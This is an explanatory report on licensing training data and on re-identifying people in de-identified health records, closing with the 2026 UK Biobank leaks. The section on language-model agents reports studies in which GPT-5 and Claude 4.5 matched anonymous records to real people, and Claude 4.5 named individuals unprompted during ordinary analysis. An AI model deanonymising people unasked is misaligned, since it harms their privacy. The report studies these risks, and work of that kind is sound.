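| Common Pile | 8 terabytes | Public domain and open licences | EleutherAI and partners | Comma 7B, TinyComma 1.8B |
| Institutional Books (Harvard) | About 242 billion tokens | Early-access terms at release | Harvard Law School Library | Its makers supply text and train no model of their own |
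| Mozilla Data Collective | More than 30,000 hours in Common Voice alone | Each contributor's own; Common Voice is public domain | Mozilla Foundation | Speech models, including one from Meta |
| Te Hiku Media | About 300 hours in the 2018 campaign | Guardianship licence | A Māori broadcaster | Te Hiku's own speech recogniser |

### Collective licences

Collective licensing has long been used when there are too many rights holders to negotiate with individually. A radio station, for example, pays a songwriters' society, which divides the money among its members.

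Two recent schemes try to license content collectively for AI. Really Simple Licensing (RSL), launched in September 2025 with support from Reddit, Yahoo and other publishers, lets a website state its price in the file that tells crawlers which pages they may visit. The site can charge for each visit or for each AI answer that draws on it. The RSL Collective, a non-profit, is meant to negotiate for all its members and pass on the money. In Britain, the Copyright Licensing Agency and the two societies that pay authors and publishers announced a licence for generative AI training in April 2025. Developers would pay the agency, and the societies would distribute the fees to members, especially those too small to strike a deal alone. No major AI developer had agreed to pay when either scheme was announced, and RSL depends on crawlers choosing to obey the terms in the file.

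Norway has got much further. In late 2023 publishers' organisations there complained to the government about the use of their material in language models, and the government asked the National Library to find out how much that material mattered. The library and two universities compared models trained with and without protected newspapers and books. The models trained on the protected text were better, according to the Norwegian health directorate's page *Mímir project and training on copyright-protected material*. *Large Language Models for Norwegian Contexts*, from NTNU, one of the two universities, reports that rights holders followed the tests in meetings and had some influence on them. That probably made the later bargaining easier, because both sides had watched the same experiment.

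In December 2025 the National Library of Norway reached an agreement with Kopinor, which collects copying fees in Norway. Kopinor calls the agreement the first of its kind internationally. It allows the library to develop Norwegian and Sami models with newspaper text more than a year old. The one-year delay protects the newspapers' sales of recent news, and so does the licence for the finished models. The licence forbids users to recreate the training text deliberately. Without a separate deal, they also may not run services whose main purpose is to summarise or replace the licensed newspapers (National Library of Norway, 2026).

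Digi.no's *Første språkmodeller trent på norske aviser* reported that the library released the models in August 2026, free for public bodies and companies. Digi.no's *Rekordutbetaling til norske forfattere og utgivere* reported that Kopinor's September payment to rights holders included 45 million kroner, roughly €4 million, for training on newspapers. Individual journalists could receive up to 10,000 kroner before Christmas (Greger, 2026, *Historisk KI-avtale gir norske journalister flere tusen på konto før jul*), more than most people have received for work used to train an AI model.

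The Norwegian scheme has two limitations. Norway did not train the models from scratch on the licensed text. The base model is Google's, as *Norge betalte for teksten, men grunnmodellen er Googles* (Nygård-Hansen, 2026) pointed out, so the country paid to license its newspapers in order to improve an American model. The scheme also has a single customer, the government, which Kopinor accused in October of abruptly halting the project (*Halvgjort er ikke velgjort, Lubna!*, 2026). A collecting society that depends on one public budget is in much the same position as the grant-funded data cooperatives.

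### What developers pay for instead

Jia, Oala and colleagues (2026), in *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators*, collected 73 publicly known data deals. News was the largest category with 26, followed by images, academic work and posts by users of online platforms. OpenAI was the buyer in 24. Of the 73 deals, 57 had no published price. Fifteen deals with a known price and no revenue share total $677.3 million. Six mentioned sharing revenue with the people who made the material, and only one of those had a published sum, $2,500.

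Reddit is the best-known seller. It receives $60 million a year from Google, and it reported in its stock market filing that its data licences were worth $203 million in total, under contracts lasting two to three years. Jia and colleagues write that Reddit had "banked" this sum by early 2024, but most of it was still to come. The people who wrote the posts got nothing, as Jia and colleagues note.

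Oderinwale and Kazlauskas (2025), in *The Economics of AI Training Data*, found that 7 of 24 major deals paid the original creators. They work for Open Data Labs, a company with an interest in data that users own and sell themselves, but their count agrees in direction with that of Jia and colleagues. Among the exceptions, HarperCollins licensed books at $5,000 a title and split the money equally with the authors, and journalists at *Le Monde* receive a quarter of the revenue because their union was strong enough to demand it. These creators could claim a share through an existing contract or a union, and Norway's journalists also had a union in the negotiations, while Reddit's users had only the terms of service.

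Developers do get data through intermediaries. Reddit pools the contributions of millions of people and decides who may use them, as a data trust would, but it owes its users no duty over how it sells their posts. That makes it easier to deal with, since it obtained the rights when people signed up and can sell everything in one contract.

### Why they went around the pools

The most obvious reason is that both open collections are too small. A developer that wants tens of trillions of tokens would use them up and still have to scrape, so it would avoid no legal trouble by using them unless it accepted a weaker model.

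Permission is also expensive to obtain piece by piece. Most web pages carry no licence, and someone would have to find each owner. Kandpal and colleagues cite an estimate that paying the people who wrote training text, even at low wages, would cost billions of dollars. Industry attitudes may matter too. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026) reports a survey in which 31% of AI practitioners but only 4% of the public supported training on copyright material without consent. It suggests that practitioners see licensing as slow and costly, and adds that many of them have well-paid jobs that give them a stake in the issue.

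Data is also awkward to sell through a third party. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas observe that buyers can't judge a dataset without seeing it, and can copy it once they have. Its legal status is even harder to check. Brokers can vouch for both quality and legal status, but they add cost. Free collections hold down the price others can charge. Direct deals can also include things that a pool of old text can't offer, such as a live feed of new posts or, for News Corp, partial payment in credits for OpenAI's services. When developers want something the web doesn't have, they increasingly commission it. Mercor, which hires experts to write training data, has annual revenue of about $450 million, nearly twice what News Corp will receive from OpenAI over five years.

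There is a fairly strong case for waiting before judging these pools, though. The Common Pile is only eighteen months old, and Norway's newspapers received their first payment for AI training only in September. Scraping is also getting harder. Langlais and colleagues cite a finding that 45% of C4, a widely used web collection, now comes from sites whose terms restrict crawling. If good sites keep restricting access, pools that already have permission become more attractive.

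Court rulings could speed this up, but so far they have differed. In June 2025 an American judge held that Anthropic could lawfully train on books it had bought and scanned, but not keep a library of pirated copies. The company agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 a book. The ruling and the payment give AI developers a strong reason to stop pirating books but little reason to buy licences, since they can buy a second-hand copy for a few dollars and scan it. In November 2025 a Munich court found that OpenAI had infringed copyright in song lyrics that its models had memorised. The claimant, the German music society GEMA, sells its own AI licence.

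More rulings like the one in Munich would help collective licences most in fields such as music, where a society already represents nearly all rights holders. For text, developers would probably first sign more direct deals with the largest publishers. Small publishers and individual writers would still need someone to act for them, and developers would need a legal reason to seek their permission.

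## How can a person be found in de-identified records?

An attacker looking for someone in de-identified records usually starts with a few facts about that person and searches for the one record that matches them. Researchers have shown since the 1990s that this works on detailed records, and health data hubs hold very detailed ones. Few people are known to have done this to cause harm, and specialists disagree about how reassuring that is. In 2026, several teams showed that AI agents can do much of the searching, at a cost of a few dollars per person in one study.

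### Matching on ordinary details

The usual method is linkage. An attacker takes two sets of records about overlapping groups of people, one with names and one without, and joins them on the quasi-identifiers that appear in both. In 1997 Latanya Sweeney, then a graduate student at MIT, tried this on insurance claims for about 135,000 people in Massachusetts. A state agency had removed the names and addresses before giving the file to researchers, but left in each patient's ZIP code, birth date and sex. Sweeney bought the Cambridge voter list for $20, which gave the same three details alongside names, and found the medical record of the governor, William Weld.

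Sweeney (2000), in *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely*, explained why such matches are likely. Cambridge had 54,805 voters but 365,000 possible combinations of its five ZIP codes, two sexes and a hundred years of birth dates, so most voters had a combination to themselves. She estimated from the 1990 census that ZIP code, birth date and sex could single out 87% of Americans. Golle, in *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population*, repeated the calculation on the 2000 census and got 63%. The share falls quickly when the location is less precise. Sweeney estimated 53% with the town instead of the ZIP code and 18% with the county, according to *Identifiability Project*, from her research group, the Data Privacy Lab.

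The method still worked in 2013, when Sweeney's team tried it on volunteers who had put their DNA and health details online through the Personal Genome Project. Of 1,130 profiles, about 579 gave a ZIP code, birth date and sex. The team matched names to 241 of those without using the DNA, and the project confirmed that 97% of the names were correct if nicknames counted, according to *Reidentifying Anonymous Data* (Schneier, 2013).

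In 2002 Sweeney published a remedy, k-anonymity. A dataset is k-anonymous if every record shares its combination of quasi-identifiers with at least *k* − 1 others. To reach *k* = 10, the dataset's owner might replace birth dates with birth years and ZIP codes with larger districts until every group of matching records had at least ten members.

Grouping patients with similar details can still fail to protect them. If all ten men in a group have HIV, anyone who knows that a neighbour is among them learns his diagnosis without picking out his row. The owner also has to guess which details an attacker will know. That is feasible for a table with a birth date and an address, but in a long medical history, a colleague might remember any of the appointments. If the owner treats every date as a quasi-identifier, almost no two patients are alike, and the groups must be so broad that the data is useless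 for most research.

### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that a dataset covers 413,000 people whose birth months are spread evenly over 30 years. The 360 birth months and two sexes give 720 combinations, with about 574 people in each. An attacker who knows only someone's sex and birth month has about 573 other candidates to rule out.

Suppose the attacker also knows that the person had a particular operation, which 10% of people in every cell have had. That leaves about 57 others. If the operations are spread evenly over 300 months and the attacker knows the month, the expected number of others who match is 57/300, or about 0.19. When matches are rare and independent, the chance that the person is unique is about *e* to the power of minus the expected number, which here is *e*^−0.19, or 83%. If someone else does match, the attacker can guess between the candidates. Across all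 cases, the attacker would pick the right person about 91% of the time.

The table varies what the attacker knows. The last two rows assume that the owner has replaced all months with years.

| What the attacker knows | Others expected to match | Chance the person is unique |
|---|---|---|
| Sex and birth month | 573 | Practically nil |
| The same, and that the person had the operation | 57 | Practically nil |
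| The same, with the year of the operation | 2.3 | 10% |
| The same, with the month of the operation | 0.19 | 83% |
| Sex, birth year and year of the operation | 28 | Practically nil |
| The same, with the year of a second, equally common operation | 0.11 | 90% |

Replacing months with years protects a patient when the attacker knows one event in their history, but not when the attacker knows two. Hospital histories often contain dozens of events, so patients with long illnesses are the easiest to find.

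Real data is less regular than this. Births and operations bunch together in some months, which makes people in those months harder to single out and everyone else easier. A hip replacement at 45 also stands out far more than one at 70. Records contain errors too, so a correct fact may match nobody. The assumptions probably make the 83% look more precise than it is, without exaggerating the general picture. Rocher and Morley note in *UK health data research infrastructure must take privacy risk seriously* that journalists identified a UK Biobank volunteer in 2026 from two easily known facts.

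### Does the attacker know the target is in the data?

The example assumed that the attacker knew the target was among the 413,000. In that case a unique match must be the right person, unless a record is wrong. Suppose instead that the dataset is a random 2% sample of a larger population, and the attacker does not know whether the target is in it. The population is 50 times the size of the sample, so about 9.5 other people in the population share the target's sex, birth month and month of operation. A single matching row could belong to the target or to any of them, so an attacker who named the target would be right only about one time in ten.

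A person can be unique in a dataset without being unique in the population, so a stranger who finds a single matching record cannot be sure it belongs to the person they are looking for. This uncertainty gives much less protection against people who know the target, such as an ex-partner, who may well know that the person joined the study. medConfidential argues in *Why the Biobank breaches matter to you* that the main danger comes from such people, who already know a name and perhaps the date of one operation, and want to read the rest of the record.

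Someone trying to identify a person in a national health data hub can assume that person's records are there, because nearly everyone's are and this is widely known. Opt-outs make this slightly less certain, but few patients in England have opted out.

Estimates of risk depend heavily on the kind of attacker assumed. *De-identification Methods for Open Health Data* describes how a team prepared insurance claims for an American prediction contest. To test the result, a programmer simulated an attacker who picked patients at random from the insurer's whole population, without knowing whether they were in the contest file, and repeated this 10,000 times. That is a reasonable model of a stranger, but a colleague who knew that the target was in the file would have a better chance of finding them.

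*Estimating the success of re-identifications in incomplete datasets using generative models* (Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye, 2019) tests the claim, often made by companies that release samples, that a match proves nothing because someone outside the sample may fit equally well. Its statistical model learns from the sample how common each value is and which values tend to go together, then estimates *p*, the probability that a randomly chosen person has a given combination of details. In a population of *n* people, someone with that combination is unique with probability (1 − *p*)^(*n* − 1), the same calculation as in the example above.

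The model worked well on 210 populations drawn from census and survey data, even with a 1% sample. When it rated someone more than 95% likely to be unique, it was wrong in about one case in fifteen. Critics had argued that Sweeney could not have been sure she had found Governor Weld, because the voter list left out anyone who had not registered, and another man with the same details might have lived nearby. The model put the chance that she had found the right man at 77%. If the claims had also listed his number of children, five, the chance would have been 99.8%.

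The best-known result is that 15 demographic details would make 99.98% of people unique. Rocher and colleagues' abstract applies the figure to Americans, but they calculated it for Massachusetts. It is an estimate of uniqueness, not a re-identification rate. An attacker would need all 15 details, and they would have to match the record. The model also assumes that the sample is random or properly weighted, which volunteers for a health study are not. The work does refute the claim that sampling alone makes every match deniable, because a data owner or an attacker can now estimate which matches are reliable.

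### Australia's Medicare records

In August 2016 Australia's health department put the medical bills of a tenth of the population, about 2.9 million people, online for anyone to download. The bills covered the years 1984 to 2014. The department had replaced the identity numbers of patients and doctors with codes, removed some rare events and shifted every date at random by up to two weeks. By September a team at the University of Melbourne had worked out how to reverse the doctors' codes, and the department took the file down. *Health Data in an Open World* (Culnane, Rubinstein and Teague, 2017) then showed that patients could also be identified without breaking any code, by linking their records to information known from other sources.

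Teague began by searching for herself. The file contained 17,310 women born in the same year as her. Only 59 of them had given birth in the two years when her children were born, and 23 of those lived in her state. None matched the exact dates, so she was not in the sample. If she had been, her record would have been the only match. More than 55,000 women in the file had a unique combination of birth year and children's birth dates. The team tested whether shifting the dates further would have hidden them. A shift of up to 28 days still left 30,000 women unique. A shift of up to 90 days left more than 9,000 unique and would have made the dates of little use for studying pregnancy.

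The team then collected facts about well-known Australians from news stories and Wikipedia, such as the births of their children, sports injuries and reported operations. They turned these into 43 searches and got seven unique matches. They estimated that three or four of the seven were probably right by checking the rarer operations against national statistics, which showed how many other patients of about the same age had the same operation in the same state and month.

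The same check exposed a false match. One senator had publicly described having tuberculosis, which is rare in Australia, and the file contained one man of the right age who had been tested for it. The researchers were fairly confident they had found the senator until national statistics showed four such tests in that age group and period. Less careful or malicious researchers would have attributed a stranger's medical history to him.

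Australia's privacy regulator nevertheless concluded that the patients were "not reasonably identifiable", according to *Stop the Open Data Bus, We Want to Get Off* (2019), a later paper by the Melbourne researchers. The government also tried and failed to make it a crime to re-identify its published data. The team had found only a handful of people, and was not certain of all of them, but it had looked for only a handful. Culnane and colleagues estimated that the work took about the level of skill taught in an undergraduate computing degree.

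### Genomes, faces and chest X-rays

Some kinds of medical data carry their own identifiers, which removing names and dates does not touch.

In 2008 a team led by Nils Homer showed that someone with a person's DNA profile could tell from a genetic study's published averages alone whether that person had taken part. Each average shifts very slightly towards the DNA of each participant, and over many thousands of positions the shifts add up. This was an early form of membership inference. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) took such averages off its public website, then made most of them public again in 2018 after deciding that the risk was low enough.

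In 2013, Melissa Gymrek and colleagues used anonymous published genomes to identify nearly 50 people. Men usually inherit both their Y chromosome and their surname from their father, so the team looked up markers from the genomes on free genealogy websites to find likely surnames. They then narrowed the search using age and state, which the research projects had also published. They estimated that the surname step would succeed for about 12% of white American men. The genealogy databases have since grown, and in 2018 Gymrek's co-author Yaniv Erlich and others estimated that a database of 1.3 million people would contain a third cousin or closer relative for about 60% of Americans of European descent.

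Researchers have also tried to predict eye colour, hair colour and similar traits from DNA and match them to photographs on the web, but *Re-identification of individuals in genomic datasets using public face images* found that this seldom picks out the right genome. Success was fairly low even when the researchers knew the person's real traits and did not have to read them from a photograph, because too many people share traits such as brown eyes and brown hair.

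A head scan is much more revealing, because software can rebuild the face from it. In 2019 Christopher Schwarz and colleagues at the Mayo Clinic used face-recognition software to match photographs of 84 volunteers to faces rebuilt from their MRI scans. The software chose the right scan for 83% of them. In a 2021 follow-up with 157 volunteers, it matched 97%. Programs that remove the face from a scan reduced this to between 28% and 38%. A stranger would have to search far more than 157 faces, which is harder, but the task is easier for anyone with a photograph of one suspected participant.

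Chest X-rays can also be used to find a person, though this is less obvious. In 2022 Kai Packhäuser and colleagues at the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg trained a neural network on a public collection of about 112,000 X-rays to judge whether two images came from the same person. It was right about 95% of the time, even for images taken years apart. The network cannot name anyone, but someone with a named X-ray, such as a hospital employee or an insurer, could use it to find the same patient's other images in a "de-identified" collection, along with any diagnoses attached to them. Some of the same researchers later built a tool that subtly distorts X-rays to make matching harder while keeping most of the diagnostic detail. A hub would have to apply such a tool before sharing images for AI training.

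### The case for de-identification

Defenders of de-identification reply that the famous attacks all succeeded against data that nobody had de-identified properly. El Emam, Jonker and colleagues (2011) make this argument most thoroughly in *A Systematic Review of Re-Identification Attacks on Health Data*. They screened about 1,500 articles and found 14 attacks in which someone had re-identified people. On average, these attacks re-identified about a quarter of the records, and about a third in health data. But most of the attacks were small, and the true average for health data could have been anywhere from zero to 74%.

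Only two of the 14 tests used data that met a recognised standard. In one, British researchers matched census records to a household survey and confirmed very few of the matches. Only the other test, which the US health department commissioned, used health data. Its 15,000 records had been de-identified under the "Safe Harbor" rule in American health privacy law. The rule requires the removal of 18 kinds of detail, including every part of a date except the year and, in general, all but the first three digits of the ZIP code. The researchers correctly identified two people, or 0.013% of the total.

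*New Study Shows Need for De-identification Best Practices*, a response from the Future of Privacy Forum, an American think tank, argued that Sweeney's identification of Personal Genome Project volunteers was not evidence against de-identification, because the volunteers had published their full birth dates and ZIP codes. *Dispelling the Myths Surrounding De-identification* (Cavoukian and El Emam, 2011) called anonymisation "a strong tool for protecting privacy". Cavoukian was then Ontario's privacy commissioner and later resigned from Sidewalk Labs over de-identification.

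El Emam and colleagues considered what would happen if data holders gave up on de-identification. Some would ask every patient for consent, and their research would have the same skew as UK Biobank's. Others would share records with more identifying detail. Either might be worse for patients than a small risk of linkage.

Four years after the review, El Emam, Jonker and colleagues (2015) disclosed in *Correction* that El Emam had founded Privacy Analytics, a de-identification company, and that all the reviewers did consulting work on the subject. This commercial interest is a reason to read their conclusions closely, but other researchers can check the count of attacks, and later reviews have not overturned it. Behre, Kesztyüs and colleagues (2026), in *Proposal of a procedure to stratify the reidentification risk of medical data*, cite 30 successful attacks published between 2011 and 2016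 on all kinds of data. They still found so few on patient records that they had to widen their search to other fields.

The stronger objection is that Safe Harbor protects people by deleting much of what AI developers want. Foresight and Delphi-2M learned from the order and timing of illnesses, and a model cannot learn that a stroke tends to follow an operation by three weeks if the data includes only the year. The last row of the worked example suggests that even year-only dates protect people poorly when the history is long. The 0.013% figure is good evidence about coarse records but very weak evidence about the detailed, dated histories that national hubs hold, for which no comparable test exists.

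### Would anyone hear about an attack?

Few malicious cases are known, which defenders reasonably count in their favour. Researchers carried out 11 of the 14 attacks in El Emam's review to show or measure a risk, and the rest were by journalists or connected with court cases. But a lack of reports is evidence of safety only if an attack would probably come to light. If each attack had a 1% chance of being reported, there would be a 37% chance that none of 100 attacks was reported.

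Researchers and journalists publish their attacks, but an insurer would not. Culnane and colleagues explain how easily an insurer could have used the Medicare file. They added up what the government had paid for each patient in 2014 and found that nearly 900,000 of 2.1 million patients had a unique total. An insurer that knew most of its customers' bills could have matched them on such totals and read decades of their other treatment. Customers whose applications failed would have had no way to find out why. El Emam and colleagues mention an anecdote about a banker who matched loan applications to a cancer registry to see which borrowers were ill, and they acknowledge that unpublished attacks, successful or not, could change their averages.

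Malicious re-identification might really be rare, though, because criminals who want medical records can steal them with the names still attached. American health organisations reported 725 data breaches in 2023, involving more than 133 million records, according to figures that Behre and colleagues cite. An attacker with that option has little reason to spend a week on linkage, so there could be few cases even if de-identification were quite weak.

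The exceptions tend to target a particular person. In 2021 The Pillar, a Catholic news site, used commercially sold location data linked to a dating app to work out that a senior American priest had been using the app, and he resigned. The public knows about the case because The Pillar wanted to publish it, but a man who looked up his former wife's psychiatric history would keep quiet about it.

The lack of reported cases is probably evidence against large-scale abuse, because anyone who blackmailed thousands of patients, or sold their names, would leave victims who found out about one another. It is almost worthless as evidence about single lookups by people who know their target, which are the easiest attacks to carry out.

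### What language-model agents change

Until recently, identifying many people in de-identified records required either neat tables that a program could match or many hours of an investigator's time. AI agents can search the web and run code on their own, which reduces the need for either.

In 2006 Netflix published film ratings from about half a million subscribers, with code numbers in place of names, and two computer scientists later showed that a few known ratings were often enough to find a subscriber's row. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) repeated this attack with AI agents. The agents were given a pool of 1,000 subscribers and, for each target, two slightly altered ratings with approximate dates. With only general instructions, GPT-5 found the right row 79% of the time, compared with 56% to 60% for the original method, which specialists had designed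 for the purpose. Claude 4.5 found it 53% of the time. Both models, which are now more than a year old, did much better with four or more ratings.

The agents sometimes named people without being asked to. In a separate test with invented records, Claude 4.5 linked the anonymous person to a name in 16 of 20 cases while doing an ordinary analysis. If a data body lets researchers use AI assistants, a well-meaning researcher might learn someone's identity without trying to.

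Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tested whether an LLM agent could identify people from ordinary text. They took 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn pages, removed names and other direct identifiers, and gave the agent a summary of what each user had written. The agent named 226 of them correctly and 25 wrongly, and declined to name most of the others. Each attempt cost $1 to $4. As Lermen and colleagues acknowledge, people who publish their LinkedIn page are presumably less careful about privacy than most, so the two-thirds success rate is too high for the average anonymous account.

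Removing names from text does little to prevent identification. *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) generated 822 interviews based on real people with public web pages, and the best models identified the person in about 48% of them. After a standard tool masked names, places and organisations in 143 interviews that at least one model had solved, at least one model still identified the person in 85% of them, mostly from combinations such as a job, a project and a period of time. Two of the five best performers were models that anyone can download and run, so a safeguard at one AI company would not prevent people from using AI this way. When the stronger models reported being confident, they were right at least 89% of the time, so an attacker could skip most of the checking.

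The match rate was much lower for real interviews. Wen and Li also examined 1,250 published interviews about work, from which Anthropic had removed identifying details, and found 43 matches (3.4%) that passed their checks. They could not confirm these matches because nobody outside Anthropic knows who took part.

None of these studies used hospital records. The agents succeeded because their targets had written about their work or had web pages describing it, whereas most patients have never posted the date of an operation. Coded hospital data doesn't include details like job titles or research projects, but doctors' letters and notes do. *What is the patient re-identification risk from using de-identified clinical free text* observes that none of the health attacks in El Emam's review involved clinical text. Text is also what language model developers most want from hospitals, so the new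 results are most relevant to hubs that plan to release it.

Lermen and colleagues argue that the models mainly make attacks cheaper, since a skilled investigator could notice the same clues. If an investigator's day costs several hundred dollars, the likely gain exceeds the cost only when the target is someone like a politician or a celebrity, but at $4 a person, an employer might try it on every applicant. Lower costs also make it practical to start from the records. *Measuring re-identification risk using a synthetic estimator to enable data sharing* describes an attacker who picks a record and then looks for the person it describes. Doing that for all 413,000 records in the worked example, at the price in Lermen's study, would cost between $413,000 and about $1.7 million. A prankster could not afford that, but a large company or a foreign intelligence service could, provided it can get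 a copy of the records.

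## What did the UK Biobank leaks of 2026 show?

By 2026, copies of UK Biobank's de-identified health records had been getting out for years, and anyone trying to identify a person in the records first needs a copy. Researchers had posted parts of the records on public websites by mistake, and in April 2026 three sellers advertised the data on a Chinese second-hand marketplace. The data left through institutions that UK Biobank had approved and that had signed a contract not to share it, and investigators have found no evidence that anyone broke into UK Biobank's systems.

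UK Biobank attracted many AI teams partly because it was willing to send them the data, but doing so also created thousands of copies that could leak.

### Twelve years of downloads

UK Biobank opened to researchers in 2012. An institution applied with a project, and staff checked that the applicants were genuine researchers and that the work was health research in the public interest. Once the institution had signed a material transfer agreement, its researchers could download the records to their own computers. The agreement forbade the institution to share or sell the data and required it to delete its copy when the project ended, normally after three years. In a report published in June (UK Biobank, 2026), the charity's Oversight Committee defends the downloads as normal practice at a time when the software behind today's secure data environments was not available.

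UK Biobank at first gave each project only the data it needed for a specific question. It began to give researchers broad datasets to explore when genetic data arrived in 2016 and 2017, and applications from abroad rose sharply. Broad datasets suit machine learning, which is used to find patterns that nobody specified in advance, but each copy also reveals more about participants.

In 2020 UK Biobank built a cloud platform, the Research Analysis Platform, because its volunteers' whole genomes would take up more storage than most universities could afford. The platform opened to all approved researchers in September 2021. They could analyse the genome sequences only there, but could still download almost everything else. By mid-2024 UK Biobank had sent data to more than 4,000 projects. It then made the platform the default and stopped downloads, with a few exceptions. About 3,000 projects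 that were still running kept their copies.

Researchers could get around the platform's block on downloads. UK Biobank marked its own files as non-downloadable, but it had to let researchers download their results because journals require them. Someone could therefore alter a table of participants' records, save it as a results file and download it. The contract and the compulsory training forbade this, but nobody checked files before they were downloaded, and the company running the platform looked for suspicious downloads only afterwards.

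UK Biobank knew about the gap. In 2025 it agreed with NHS England and the government that GP records would not go onto the platform until it could check outputs, so the new data would have a protection the existing data lacked. Nearly 5,000 researchers used the platform each month, and UK Biobank estimates on its data security page that checking their files by hand would take about 80 full-time staff. It decided to wait for an automated system instead, which UK Biobank (2026) estimated would cost about £2 million when it invited bids. Assuming a human checker costs £50,000 a year, 80 of them would cost £4 million a year, a fifth of what Wellcome gave to set up the platform.

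In March 2026, medConfidential complained in *Annex 4 UK Biobank* that the platform was running "seemingly without output checking" and that no one independent had assessed it. The listings became known in April.

### Participant data on GitHub

Scientific journals increasingly expect researchers to publish the code behind their results, and many put it on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. Some uploaded participants' records with it. UK Biobank first noticed this in 2022, had the researcher remove the data and reminded other researchers of the rules. It happened more often in 2025, as more journals asked for code. In a letter to participants, Collins (2026), UK Biobank's chief executive, described the charity's response, including a tool that researchers must run on their code before publishing it and daily automated searches of the code websites. UK Biobank also suspended a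 major American university because one of its researchers had been careless.

Neither Collins nor the Oversight Committee said how many times UK Biobank had to have data taken down. Collins wrote that "a small proportion" of researchers were responsible. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to the Oversight Committee report into data security*, Luc Rocher, who led the 2019 work on estimating re-identification risk, put the number of public leaks in the past year in the hundreds. Both could be right, since 1% of UK Biobank's 20,000 or more approved scientists would be at least 200 people.

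Deleting a file from GitHub leaves other people's copies in place. Some websites archive public code, and the committee names one of them, Software Heritage, among the places where participant data has turned up. Collins told participants that UK Biobank had got the data removed from an archive that The Guardian had mentioned.

The committee blamed the problem on the earlier downloads. A researcher who works entirely on the platform has no data files to upload by accident, but about 1,500 institutions had received permission to download data to their own machines. About 700 institutions whose contracts had ended had not confirmed deleting the data. Another 200 or so held exemptions from the 2024 policy, typically until the end of 2026. The committee also thought some institutions might have downloaded records from the platform against the rules.

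### The Guardian's test

In March 2026, journalists at The Guardian tried to find two volunteers in leaked UK Biobank data. They identified one woman's record using only her month of birth and the month of an operation, but could not find the other volunteer's.

A match on so few details is not surprising, but one success in two attempts is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 1% to 99%. The second attempt may have failed because the volunteer was missing from the leaked file, or because the hospital recorded a different date from the one the volunteer remembered.

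Collins replied that after 14 years UK Biobank had no evidence of any participant being "unwillingly identified". He also argued that the test did not show a failure of confidentiality, because the woman had given the journalists her own details and intended to stay in the study.

Her cooperation made the test ethical but did not make the search easier. A former husband or a colleague might know the same two facts without asking her. Collins has a stronger point about strangers, who would seldom know them.

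The claim that nobody has been identified is harder to assess, since people who look someone up seldom announce it. The Oversight Committee expressed it as a rate, "<1 in 500,000 over a period of 14 years", which would make sense only if UK Biobank learned of every case. The committee's risk expert found that UK Biobank's monitoring had missed all of the April listings, which were public advertisements that mentioned it by name. Monitoring that missed those would have little chance of detecting someone looking up an ex-partner in a file on a laptop.

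### Three listings on Xianyu

On 14 April 2026 a researcher, presumably in China, anonymously emailed UK Biobank to say that someone was selling its participants' data on Xianyu, Alibaba's marketplace for second-hand goods. Staff searched the site and found more than 160 related listings from about 100 sellers. Most offered help with analysis, or summary statistics that anyone can download for free. Three appeared to offer participants' records.

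UK Biobank could trace these leaks because each project has different code numbers in place of participants' names, so a screenshot of a few rows was enough to identify the project the data came from.

One listing offered tables covering all 500,000 participants, including diagnosis codes. Staff posed as a buyer, obtained screenshots and traced them to the Second Xiangya Hospital. The lead researcher there reported that a postgraduate who was not registered on the project had used a colleague's login to export the data. Tongji Hospital, the source of another listing, reported that a temporary employee, also unregistered, had used a registered researcher's account to export the data and had then put it up for sale.

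The remaining listing is still partly unexplained. Its screenshot showed code numbers from a project run by Beijing Chao-Yang Hospital with the China-Japan Union Hospital. The lead researcher in Beijing contacted the seller, reviewed the dataset on offer and told UK Biobank that it was not from their project. UK Biobank found that it came from a project at Shanghai Ninth People's Hospital that had three collaborating institutions. The committee could not explain how a screenshot from one project was used to advertise data from another. One possibility is that the seller had collected data from several projects, which would be more worrying than a leak by a single dishonest employee.

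On 25 April a second anonymous researcher accused MUMDATA, a Chinese company that teaches medical data analysis, of using participants' records without permission. UK Biobank traced a screenshot in the company's training materials to a project at Soochow University. The researcher had also supplied a sample dataset, which UK Biobank could not link to any particular project.

The committee believes that nobody bought any data through the listings, but its evidence for this is limited. Sellers on Xianyu have to deliver files by other means, such as a cloud drive, so they still have the data after an advertisement is taken down. At least one seller apparently let the Beijing researcher examine a dataset, and a contractor working for UK Biobank obtained an extract of the Tongji data. The committee also acknowledged that it relied heavily on the hospitals' accounts, which it had little chance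 to verify, and that it did not know who the sellers were or why they were selling. UK Biobank had only begun to review the platform's download logs, which go back to mid-2024 and may be incomplete.

Even so, the committee concluded that the incident had been "contained rapidly", citing the lack of confirmed sales and the low chance of anyone being identified. John Danesh, a Cambridge epidemiologist who sits on UK Biobank's access committee, went further, telling the Science Media Centre that swift action had "prevented any data from being sold". The committee's evidence doesn't support that much confidence.

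### Telling the participants

In his March letter Collins had assured participants that there had been no data breach and that UK Biobank would have told them if there had. In April most of them learned of the listings from someone else. UK Biobank's full board learned of them a week after the anonymous email. A minister told the House of Commons about the listings on 23 April and called them an "unacceptable abuse" of the charity's data, according to Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 23rd April 2026* (2026). UK Biobank posted a statement at the same time but took until 1 May to email about 313,000 participants and until 7 May to post letters to another 112,000. The committee found that this delay caused more dissatisfaction than anything else.

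Few participants withdrew after the leaks. By 22 May, 158 of the roughly 425,000 whom UK Biobank could contact had confirmed that they were withdrawing, and another 109 had not decided. Earlier news stories about access for researchers in China had led to 166 withdrawals. In 2021, more than a million NHS patients opted out in a single month over a plan to collect GP records, although no data had leaked. People who chose to take part in research may well be more forgiving than patients who find out that their records are about to be used. Some may also have seen little point in withdrawing, since it would not delete copies already on other people's computers.

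### Nine recommendations

Most of the committee's members sit on UK Biobank's board or its advisory committees. The committee made nine recommendations, and the board accepted all of them.

| Subject | What the committee recommended |
|---|---|
| Reporting to the board | Tell a standing committee of the board within 24 hours of an incident |
| Contacting participants | Be able to email or write to everyone on the same day |
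| UK Biobank's own systems | Commission an outside security review |
| Access procedures | Review them from end to end, including tougher sanctions for researchers |
| Detection | Set up a security team to look for misuse and exposed data |
| Data already downloaded | Get it deleted, and audit the results according to risk |
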